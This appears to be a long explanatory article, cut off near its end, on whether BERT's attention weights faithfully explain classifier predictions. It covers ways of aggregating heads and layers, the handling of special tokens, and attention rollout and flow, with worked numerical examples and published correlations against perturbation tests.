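# Explaining BERT's predictions with attention weights: method, cost, stability and comparison with perturbation

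## BERT, attention weights and explanations of a trained model

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, or lists of numbers, that a classifier or search engine can use. Researchers at Google released it in 2018. For every text, BERT computes a large set of attention weights. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the vector at one position contributes when the network computes a new vector for another position.

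Many people read attention weights as an explanation of a model's prediction, but researchers dispute this reading. Suppose a classifier built on BERT labels a film review negative, and the word "dull" has a high attention weight. People usually conclude from the weight that "dull" drove the prediction. The main alternative is to change the input and observe how the output changes.

BERT is old for its field, but people still use it and its successors heavily as classifiers. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, in March 2025. Park, Lee and Kang (2026) write in *UltraBERT* that encoders, the type of model BERT belongs to, "remain essential for non-generative applications". Cost is a large part of the reason. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) trained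 BERT to sort short film-review phrases into positive and negative. It scored 94.42 out of 100 on macro F1, an accuracy-like measure that gives each class equal weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model from 2025, scored 94.41 with a few worked examples in its prompt. A million requests cost about 8 dollars with BERT and about 600 with Claude. On full-length reviews, Claude did better, scoring 96.48 against BERT's 93.43.

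### From a text to a prediction

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common words are single tokens, and the tokenizer splits words that are missing from the vocabulary. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) gives the example of "artist" becoming "art" and "##ist", where the two hash signs mark a continuation. The tokenizer also adds [CLS] at the start of every input and [SEP] at the end and between two texts that are entered together. The one-word review "dull" therefore becomes the three tokens [CLS], dull and [SEP]. An input can have at most 512 tokens.

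Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the text it belongs to (the first or the second of a pair). In BERT-base, each vector has 768 numbers, and each of the 12 layers in turn replaces every vector with a new one of the same size. The network has 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two stages of training. In pre-training, they picked 15 percent of the tokens in books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. Fine-tuning adapts the network to a particular task with labelled examples. For classification, the only new part is an output matrix with one row of 768 numbers per label, so a positive/negative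 classifier needs 1,536 new parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts these along with all the old ones. The classifier multiplies the final [CLS] vector by the matrix to get one score per label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

In this design, the words of the review can affect the prediction only through the information the 12 layers carry into the [CLS] position. This is why people who want to explain a BERT classifier often look at the attention weights in the [CLS] row.

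A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to output probabilities. It is a convenient unit for measuring how much compute an explanation takes, because some explanations need one forward pass and others need thousands.

Fine-tuning BERT involves random choices, including the order of the training examples and the starting values of the output matrix. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, so a different seed gives a different run. The larger BERT sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues restarted fine-tuning several times from the same pre-trained network, varying both the order and the starting values, and kept the best run. Runs can also agree closely, as in Valdes Gonzalez's report of a BERT score of 94.42 with a standard deviation of only 0.10 over three seeds. Two runs with the same accuracy may still differ in their attention weights.

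### One attention head in numbers

Each of BERT-base's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads working in parallel, 144 in all. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this mechanism and the Transformer, the family of networks to which BERT belongs.

A head multiplies each incoming vector by three learned matrices (and adds a learned constant) to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In BERT-base these have 64 numbers each. To compute the new vector for position *i*, the head compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j*, including *i* itself. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Softmax then converts the comparisons into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

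αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*, oᵢ is the head's output at position *i*, and *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dot products tend to be larger when *d* is larger, which would push the softmax weights towards 0 or 1 and make training difficult. Dividing by √d counteracts this.

This example uses the three-token review and an invented head whose vectors have four numbers instead of 64, so √d is 2. The query at [CLS] is (1, 2, 0, 1).

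| Token | Key | Query·key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| dull | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| [SEP] | (2, −1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The head's output at [CLS] is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, which comes to (0.24, 0.67, 0.91, 0.09). On the usual reading, "dull" received two-thirds of the attention from [CLS].

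However, a token's contribution to the output also depends on the value vector that its attention weight multiplies. If the value vector at [CLS] were ten times as long, (10, 0, 10, 0), [CLS] would add 2.4 to the first and third entries of the output, while "dull" would still add 0.67 to the second and third. [CLS] would then contribute far more than "dull", even though every attention weight in the table would stay the same.

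The head does the same calculation for the other two positions. This gives a 3 × 3 matrix in which each row sums to 1. The layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads and mixes them with another matrix. A text of *n* tokens produces 144 × *n*² attention weights, or about 38 million at the maximum length of 512. Anyone who wants a single score per word has to decide which of these weights to keep and how to combine them.

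### What the weights leave out

Attention is only one part of a layer. The layer also has a residual connection, which adds each position's input vector to the output of the attention heads. The layer then rescales the sum (layer normalization). A token's own vector therefore passes through the layer by a route that the attention weights don't measure.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the average new vector in BERT comes from the same position. The researchers split each new vector into the share from other positions and the share from the same position, and compared the lengths of the two. They ran pre-trained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Judged by attention weights alone, 97.1 percent of the average vector came from other positions. This fell to 85.2 percent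 when they included the value vectors, 22.3 percent when they added the residual connection, and 18.8 percent when they added layer normalization. This last share ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent. Most of their findings held across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different seeds.

So a weight of 0.67 on "dull" describes a share of what the head adds, and that addition may be a small part of the layer's output vector. However, a vector's length is only a rough guide to its importance, because a short vector can still change the classifier's prediction if it points in the right direction, and small additions can build up over 12 layers.

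The attention weights also omit the feed-forward network, which follows attention in each layer. This network expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 768. It processes each position separately, so it moves no information between words. But each vector it receives already mixes information from several words, and the network can strengthen one word's contribution and weaken another's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) report in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that the feed-forward network holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters.

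To see whether feed-forward networks really alter the mixture, that study drew up a map of how much each token contributed to each position, before and after each component, and compared the maps by rank correlation. This measure ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. It is 1 when two lists put the items in the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The version in the study, Spearman's, is

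ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1))

where *D* is the difference between an item's two ranks, *n* is the number of items and there are no ties. If one method ranks four words 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. A second version, Kendall's tau, counts pairs. Here the methods agree on the order of five pairs out of six and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The same small disagreement gives different numbers, which matters when comparing studies that use different versions.

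In BERT-base, the feed-forward networks changed the maps by 0.21 on average (measured as 1 − ρ), and by more in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The residual connection and normalization around each network cancelled part of its effect. The reordering is moderate on average but strong in some of the late layers, which people consult most often for explanations.

### High attention as an explanation

A post-hoc explanation is one produced after a model has been trained, without changing the model. Reading the attention weights of a trained BERT classifier fits that definition. Terminology varies, however, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) classifies attention as "intrinsic", meaning that the explanation relies on the model's own architecture.

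Attention weights are appealing as explanations because BERT already computes them, so they need no second model or extra runs. Each row sums to 1, so the weights look like percentages of importance, and they display well as a heatmap, with the words of the review shaded from pale to dark. They also seem to avoid a standard complaint about post-hoc methods. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) criticises such methods for relying on approximations instead of the model's own computation, and attention weights are part of that computation.

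When they introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues mentioned "more interpretable models" as a possible side benefit. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention "naturally interpretable" because each weight has a clear meaning in the calculation. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, trace the popularity of attention as an explanation to that idea, and warn that published pictures of attention often show hand-picked examples. *Learning to Explain* (2026) still uses the last-layer weight from [CLS] to a token as a measure of how strongly BERT relies on that token for its prediction.

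Clark and colleagues are right that an attention weight has a clear meaning, but that meaning is narrow, since the weight is only the multiplier on one value vector in one head. Inferring from it that a word drove the prediction also requires that the value vector is large enough to matter, that the vector at that position still mainly represents the word printed there, and that the later steps carry the contribution through to the final [CLS] vector. The contribution must also change the classifier's scores.

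A gradient addresses the last of these conditions more directly. It is the rate at which an output changes in response to a tiny change in the model's input or in a quantity inside the model. If raising an attention weight by 0.01 raises the probability of "negative" by 0.02, the gradient is about 2. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) states that raw weights indicate where the model attends, but not whether attending there affects the output. The method it describes therefore multiplies each weight by its gradient.

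Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. A heatmap that darkens "dull" in a negative review is highly plausible because a human reader would have picked the same word, but the classifier may have relied on something else.

They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because a sensible-looking heatmap would signal a correct answer, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Neither better decisions nor human approval of the highlighted words is therefore evidence that an explanation is faithful. A judge who is given a convincing but unfaithful explanation for a prediction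 that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge given no explanation at all.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it fails, and a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but too unreliable for question answering. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the heatmap. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model.

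## Reading attention weights from a fine-tuned BERT

To explain a prediction with attention weights, the user runs the text through the classifier, saves the 144 attention matrices and reduces them to one score per word. There is no standard way to do this reduction. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) lists 14 ways of combining BERT-base's heads (average them, multiply them or pick one of the 12), 14 ways of combining its layers and four ways of reading scores off the resulting matrix. Together, these options give 784 possible explanations of the same prediction from the same weights.

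### Running the text and saving the weights

Hugging Face's Transformers software library is a common tool for reading attention weights. According to its BERT documentation, the output_attentions setting makes the model return its attention weights along with its prediction. The weights come as one block of numbers per layer, containing a matrix for each head.

The user also has to select the basic attention method, which the library calls "eager". Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that this method builds the full attention matrix in memory, while the faster methods, including the default, rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. All of them do the same computation, so switching to "eager" uses more memory but doesn't change the prediction, apart from rounding.

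Dropout, which sets a random tenth of BERT's attention weights to zero during training, has to be off when the user reads the weights. Otherwise, two runs on the same review give different weights. When the user runs several reviews at once, the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. A mask keeps the model from giving these tokens any weight, but they still have their own rows in each matrix, which the user should delete before averaging over rows.

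The weights should come from the fine-tuned classifier, because fine-tuning changes them. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) compared BERT-base's attention matrices before and after fine-tuning on seven language tasks. The last two layers changed most on six of them. This matters because people often read their explanations from the last layer.

### Choosing layers and heads

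According to Mylonas and colleagues, the most common choice in the literature is to average the attention weights over all heads and layers. The user then doesn't have to choose among them, but the average mixes early layers, where each vector still mostly represents one token, with late layers, where each vector includes a lot of context.

Another common choice is to use only the last layer, which is closest to the classifier. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) averages the heads of this layer, on the grounds that deeper layers hold more abstract information. But the [CLS] vector has already collected information from the words in the 11 earlier layers. The residual connection carries that information through layer 12, and the last layer's weights don't show which words it came from. Methods that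 combine the layers try to fix this.

Averaging over all 12 heads weights them equally, even though some can make the classifier worse. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time by making each head attend equally to every token. On every task, disabling certain heads improved the classifier, and the largest gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points across tasks. Disabling the whole first layer raised one score by 3.2 points. Picking the best of 144 results exaggerates the single-head gains, but on two of the tasks disabling a random head also helped on average.

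The user could instead select heads, but it is hard to know which. Heads whose patterns look meaningful may not be the important ones. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) judged a head's importance by whether it repeatedly survived pruning, and found almost no correlation (0.015) between importance and having the kind of varied pattern that might reflect grammar or meaning.

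Mylonas and colleagues use a program to choose how to combine attention weights across layers and heads for each text. It tries all the combinations and keeps the one that does best on a test that replaces each token in turn and records how the prediction changes. They also checked which options best matched the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. Averaging came first more often than any other option, but for only 36 percent of texts when combining layers and 27 percent when combining heads, so no single option suits every text. The program also relies on altering the input, which is the method that attention is supposed to replace.

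*Learning to Explain* instead keeps the last layer's 12 heads separate. It describes each token by 24 weights, 12 from [CLS] to the token and 12 from the token to [CLS]. A small second network learns to turn these weights into a score, using words that people (or, for part of the training data, a language model) marked as important. This removes the need for a fixed rule, but the training rewards the explanation for being plausible, not for being faithful.

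### Choosing a row

Most users read the [CLS] row, which holds the weights from [CLS] to every token. They have a strong reason to do so in the last layer, because the other rows affect only vectors that the classifier doesn't use.

The same reasoning counts against some of the alternatives, such as reading the [CLS] column, which holds the weights from every token to [CLS], or taking the average or maximum of each column over all the rows. In the last layer, nearly all of these weights belong to rows that cannot have influenced the prediction, including half of the 24 weights in *Learning to Explain*. They may still correlate with a word's importance, since a head uses the same learned matrices in every row.

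The other rows do matter in earlier layers, because information from the word "dull" can move to a neighbouring word first and reach [CLS] later. When Mylonas and colleagues compared the options with the annotators' choices, the [CLS] row was best for 43 percent of texts and the [CLS] column for 24 percent. For classifiers that use all the final vectors instead of [CLS] alone, Bhan and colleagues suggest averaging all the weights.

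### Dealing with [CLS] and [SEP]

The highest weight in the row often belongs to a token that isn't in the original text. In Kovaleva and colleagues' study, [SEP] received the most attention from [CLS] in the last layer on four of the seven tasks, and punctuation did on the other three. It is useless to tell a reader that a review was classified as negative because of [SEP], so many people leave the marker tokens out.

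The result can depend on when they do this. Take the two-word review "not good" and two invented heads, ignoring the weight from [CLS] to itself:

| Attention from [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Head B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average of A and B | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| **Average first, then drop [SEP] and rescale** | **0.59** | **0.41** | |
| Head A without [SEP], rescaled | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
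| Head B without [SEP], rescaled | 0.67 | 0.33 | |
| **Drop [SEP] and rescale first, then average** | **0.46** | **0.54** | |

The most important word is "not" with the first order and "good" with the second. Averaging first lets head B dominate, because B puts 0.90 of its attention on words and A only 0.20. Rescaling first weights the two heads equally. Papers that report "average attention without special tokens" could have used either order.

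Which order makes more sense depends on what attention to [SEP] means. Clark and colleagues studied this in 2019 by running pre-trained BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments. Each segment had up to 128 tokens and consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, each followed by [SEP]. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two [SEP] tokens would together receive 1/64 of it, or less than 2 percent.

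More than 90 percent of the attention from [SEP] went to the two [SEP] tokens themselves. If [SEP] gathered information about the whole segment for other heads to pick up, its attention should have spread widely over the text. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a programming instruction that does nothing. On this view, a head puts its weight on [SEP] when it has no relevant word to attend to. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that are not nouns, most of its attention goes to [SEP].

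"What Does BERT Look At?" tested whether attention to [SEP] affects BERT's output by computing the gradient of BERT's error in predicting hidden words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, the gradients for these weights were very small, so slightly more or less attention to [SEP] made little difference to the output.

If the no-op reading is right, it is better to average the heads before rescaling. Head A, with 0.80 on [SEP], would be mostly idle, and rescaling it first would inflate its 0.15 on "good" to 0.75. But the gradient test covered only tiny changes, and moving 0.80 of a head's attention from [SEP] to the words would be a large one. The test also used a pre-trained network predicting hidden words, and a fine-tuned classifier may use [SEP] differently.

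There is also evidence that attention to a marker can carry information about words. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) measured how much each input word contributed to a head's output. By this measure, heads that attended mostly to [CLS] and [SEP] behaved much like heads with varied patterns. The vector at [SEP] may have absorbed information from the words in earlier layers. However, value vectors at [SEP] can be short, and some changes in attention leave a head's output exactly the same. Rogers and colleagues object to excluding the special tokens for a similar reason. If attention to them matters to a prediction, conclusions from the remaining weights are not justified. Users should at least report how much attention they removed, which in the example was 45 percent of the average.

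### Merging word pieces and ranking the words

Readers want one score per word, but the tokenizer split about 8 percent of the words in the data used by Clark and colleagues into pieces. Clark and colleagues add the attention going *to* a word's pieces and average the attention coming *from* them. If [CLS] gives 0.10 to "art" and 0.15 to "##ist", the word "artist" gets 0.25. If "art" gives another word 0.30 and "##ist" gives it 0.50, "artist" gives that word 0.40. The weights from each word still add up to 1, which they would not if the user averaged in both directions or added in both.

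Only the first half of the rule matters for an explanation from the [CLS] row. Adding favours words with many pieces, since each piece adds some weight, and rare words and names tend to have the most pieces. Averaging removes this advantage but can give a low score to a word whose weight is all on one piece. Mylonas and colleagues average when they score whole sentences, where adding would give the longest sentence the highest score just because of its length.

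The user can then shade the words by score or list the top few, choosing how many to include. To compare methods, *Learning to Explain* used the average number of tokens marked as important in each dataset, which was 3 for film reviews, 9 for hate speech and 15 for ungrammatical sentences. The order of the words is safer to report than the scores, because some choices, such as adding up the heads instead of averaging them, change every score but not the order.

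A ranking by attention weight cannot show whether a word counted for or against the predicted label. Softmax never produces a negative number, so a word that counted against the label can still rank first. In "not good", for example, "good" can have a high weight while it pushes the classifier towards "positive" and "not" pulls it back. Mylonas and colleagues tried to recover the sign by skipping the softmax step and using the raw comparisons between queries and keys. With this change, the standard recipe did worse on their faithfulness test, ranking last on average among the ten methods compared, partly because many explanations had only negative scores.

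One way to check the rankings from the standard recipe is to compare them with the words that experts would pick. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* used the last-layer [CLS] row to explain classifiers that detect biased news sentences. Experts had marked the biased words, averaging fewer than two tokens per biased sentence. The score was the chance that a marked token ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking would score 0.5. Fine-tuned BERT-base scored 0.523. The researchers then trained the classifier to put its last-layer attention on the marked words, and it scored 0.476 on new sentences. The heatmaps are therefore often less convincing than hand-picked examples suggest, although poor agreement with experts does not prove that the rankings are unfaithful.

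Bhan and colleagues tested whether the shading helps people. They asked 100 employees of a data science firm to sort film texts into two classes, with words shaded by attention from a six-layer version of BERT, by LIME or SHAP (two methods that alter the input), or at random. On positive and negative reviews, people took 10.5 seconds and were right 96.1 percent of the time with attention shading, compared with 11.2 seconds and 95.2 percent with random shading. On horror and comedy films, they took longer with attention shading (9.1 seconds) than with random shading (8.8 seconds). LIME and SHAP did about as well as attention overall, but the small gap between these methods and random shading suggests that the task is a weak test of them.

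### What a head tends to do

Much of the research on BERT's attention is about what each head tends to do over many texts, not about explaining predictions. Clark and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand what the model had learned and were not trying to explain its predictions, but people often cite their results in support of attention heatmaps.

The researchers first looked for simple patterns. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. The researchers then tested how well each head identified grammatical relations, without any additional training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction and compared it with the grammatical analysis of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. One head in layer 8 identified the verb that a direct object belongs to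 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for the best fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word two places to the left. Another head in the same layer matched words like "the" to their nouns 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for the baseline.

Those were the best cases, and no single head did well at grammar as a whole. The best head got 34.5 percent of all relations right, compared with 26.3 percent for a baseline. A small classifier that combined all the heads with information about the words reached 77 percent. Clark and colleagues concluded that BERT learns a good deal of syntax from predicting hidden words, and that its attention weights contain much of that syntax.

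Kovaleva and colleagues found less to interpret in fine-tuned models. They sorted about 400 attention matrices by hand into five types. In the "vertical" type, nearly every row puts its weight on the same few tokens, which shows up as vertical stripes in a picture of the matrix. The others were "diagonal" (attention to neighbouring tokens), a mixture of vertical and diagonal, "block" (attention within one of two sentences) and "heterogeneous" (everything else). Vertical matrices alone made up 30 percent of the sample. Almost all the stripes fell on [CLS] and [SEP], although the researchers had expected some to fall on meaningful words such as nouns or negations.

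They then trained an image classifier on the sorted matrices and used it to estimate the proportion of each type for each task. Between 32 and 61 percent of the matrices were heterogeneous, the only type they thought likely to reflect grammar or meaning. They call this an upper limit on the share that does so, because a matrix with no obvious pattern need not reflect either. The classifier's own errors (its F1 score was 0.86) add some uncertainty to the estimates.

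A head with a clear specialism may still have no effect on a given prediction. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that tend to link a word to the participants in the event or state it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head did not reduce accuracy on any task. In two other classifiers, which compare pairs of sentences, disabling heads pointed to a pair that mattered. Both heads put high weights on words that occur in both sentences, so the classifiers were probably matching words. This explanation is useful, but finding it required an intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field moved from visualising heads to intervening on them to learn what they cause.

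### Visualisation tools

BertViz is the best-known tool for viewing BERT's attention. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes its three views. The first draws lines between the tokens for chosen heads in one layer, with thicker lines for higher weights. The second shows thumbnails of every head in every layer. The third shows the query and key vectors used to compute each weight. BertViz displays one input at a time, which makes it easy to find a head that seems to do something sensible with that input. Vig notes that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions.

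Later tools show a head's behaviour over many inputs. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys from many texts together for BERT and two other models. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic released HeadVis, which collects examples for each head from a large body of text, from the strongest attention to the weakest. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that it covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models by June. Anthropic's *headvis* code skips the first row and column of each matrix when it looks for the highest weights, which matters to anyone adapting it for BERT because these belong to [CLS] there.

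In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5, a text-generating model, and concluded that a head's behavior on a narrow task is rarely a good guide to its behavior on text in general. Earlier research had identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text. On broader data, the same head also linked the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Another head, known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, was found to help repeat relevant content from earlier in the text more generally. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

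Claude Haiku 3.5 is much larger than BERT and reads text in one direction only, so the findings may not apply to BERT in detail. But they are a reason not to label a BERT head from its behaviour on film reviews or newspaper sentences and then use that label to explain a prediction about other text.

HeadVis also revealed a case where the word receiving the attention was itself irrelevant. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", which a heatmap of its attention would have highlighted. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries.

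## Tracing attention back to the input words

In BERT's first layer, an attention weight on "film" refers to the word "film", because the vector at that position has not yet mixed with any others. Eleven layers later, that vector also contains information from other words. A last-layer weight of 0.6 from [CLS] to "film" still shows how strongly a head draws on that position, but not which words the information came from.

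Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw this effect in a small Transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Attention patterns differed clearly between positions only in the first couple of layers. Above layer 3 the weights were almost uniform, and the researchers suggested that the vectors there may all carry similar information. They proposed two remedies, attention rollout and attention flow, which use the weights from all layers to estimate how much information from each input word reaches the final [CLS] vector.

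The two-word review "bad film" is enough to show how they work. Suppose that the network has two layers with one head each, and leave out [SEP] to keep the tables small:

| Attention weights | to [CLS] | to bad | to film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, from bad | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, from film | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2, from [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

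The other rows of layer 2 don't affect the prediction. Someone who reads raw attention from the last layer would conclude that "film" (0.6) was three times as important as "bad" (0.2).

### Attention rollout

Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of a vector that comes from each position in the layer below. The steps are:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get one matrix W per layer.
2. Replace W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere).
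3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer down to the first: A_L · … · A₂ · A₁.
4. Read the [CLS] row of the product.

The second step accounts for the residual connection. If V stands for the vectors entering a layer, the layer's output is roughly V + WV, or (W + I)V. Halving W + I makes each row sum to 1 again.

In the example, the layer 1 rows become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.25, 0.7). The [CLS] row of layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). A word can reach the final [CLS] vector by three routes, through the middle position of [CLS], "bad" or "film". Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes:

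bad: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.345

film: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.275

The remaining 0.38 is attributed to [CLS] itself. "Bad" now ranks first at 0.345, mainly because layer 1 had already mixed it into the [CLS] vector and the residual connection kept it there. That route accounts for 0.18 of the total for "bad". Another 0.075 comes through the position of "film", whose vector was one-quarter "bad" after layer 1.

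The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vectors in BERT in 2021 and found that, on average, less than a fifth of each new vector came from other positions. With A = 0.2W + 0.8I, which is closer to that measurement, "bad" gets 0.151 and "film" gets 0.140, so most of the gap between them disappears.

Papers also define rollout differently. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses I + W without halving it, which doubles every score at each layer but leaves the ranking unchanged. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) omits the identity matrix from the formula, which would give "bad" 0.58 and "film" 0.30. Comparing published rollout results therefore requires checking which version each paper used.

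### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. Each position in each layer is a junction, with a pipe to every position in the layer below. A word's score is the most that can flow from the final [CLS] position down to that word. No pipe can exceed its capacity, and inflow must equal outflow at every junction in between.

The narrowest pipe on a route limits what the route can carry, so flow takes the minimum of the weights along it instead of their product:

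bad: min(0.6, 0.3) + min(0.1, 0.9) + min(0.3, 0.25) = 0.65

film: min(0.6, 0.1) + min(0.1, 0.05) + min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.45

Adding up the routes works here because no two share a pipe. In a deeper network, many routes share pipes, so the user needs a maximum-flow algorithm, which takes far longer than rollout on long texts. The algorithm also handles each word separately, as if that word could use the whole network. The scores therefore don't add up to 1. In this example they total 1.8, including 0.70 for [CLS].

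Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as the stricter method because it passes information in exact proportion to the attention weights, while flow gives the maximum that could have passed. In their examples, rollout picked out fewer words, and flow spread its scores over a set of important ones. In game theory terms, flow's scores are the Shapley values of a particular game.

### Do the traced scores match the effect of each word?

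To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. They call this blank-out, and it is a form of leave-one-out. Their model had six layers of eight heads, used vectors of 128 numbers and predicted the verb's number correctly 96 percent of the time. These are the average rank correlations (Spearman's) between the [CLS] scores and the blank-out scores over 2,000 sentences:

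| Scores computed up to | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow clearly beat raw attention. But raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69, almost as high as either. This supports the diagnosis, because the first layer is the only one where the vectors are not yet mixed. Using raw attention from the first layer instead of the last would have fixed most of the problem on this task. The task may favour the first layer, since the answer depends on a single noun that [CLS] can pick up directly. A phrase like "not good", whose meaning depends on a combination of words, could be harder.

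The researchers also compared the scores with gradients with respect to each token's input vector. Flow had a larger advantage in this comparison, scoring 0.61 in the last layer against 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention. Raw attention scored 0.53 in the first layer.

Results on BERT-type models are much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, after fine-tuning it on film-review sentences. The last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They used only 100 sentences, and the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across them, so this is little evidence that tracing helped.

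In tests on the full BERT-base, You and colleagues compared each token's rollout score with the effect of masking that token. They used Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The correlation averaged 0.08 on single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and 0.04 on full-length reviews (IMDB). On this evidence, a word's rollout score is almost useless for predicting how much BERT's output would change without the word.

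Attention to [SEP] may be part of the reason. In Clark and colleagues' data, [SEP] received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 and attended almost only to itself. After the halving step, rollout moves to [SEP] about a quarter of the score that isn't already there in each of those five layers, and little of it returns. By the time rollout reaches layer 5, the [SEP] positions would hold roughly three-quarters of the total (1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76). Even if [SEP] is dropped at the end, the word scores come from only the remaining quarter.

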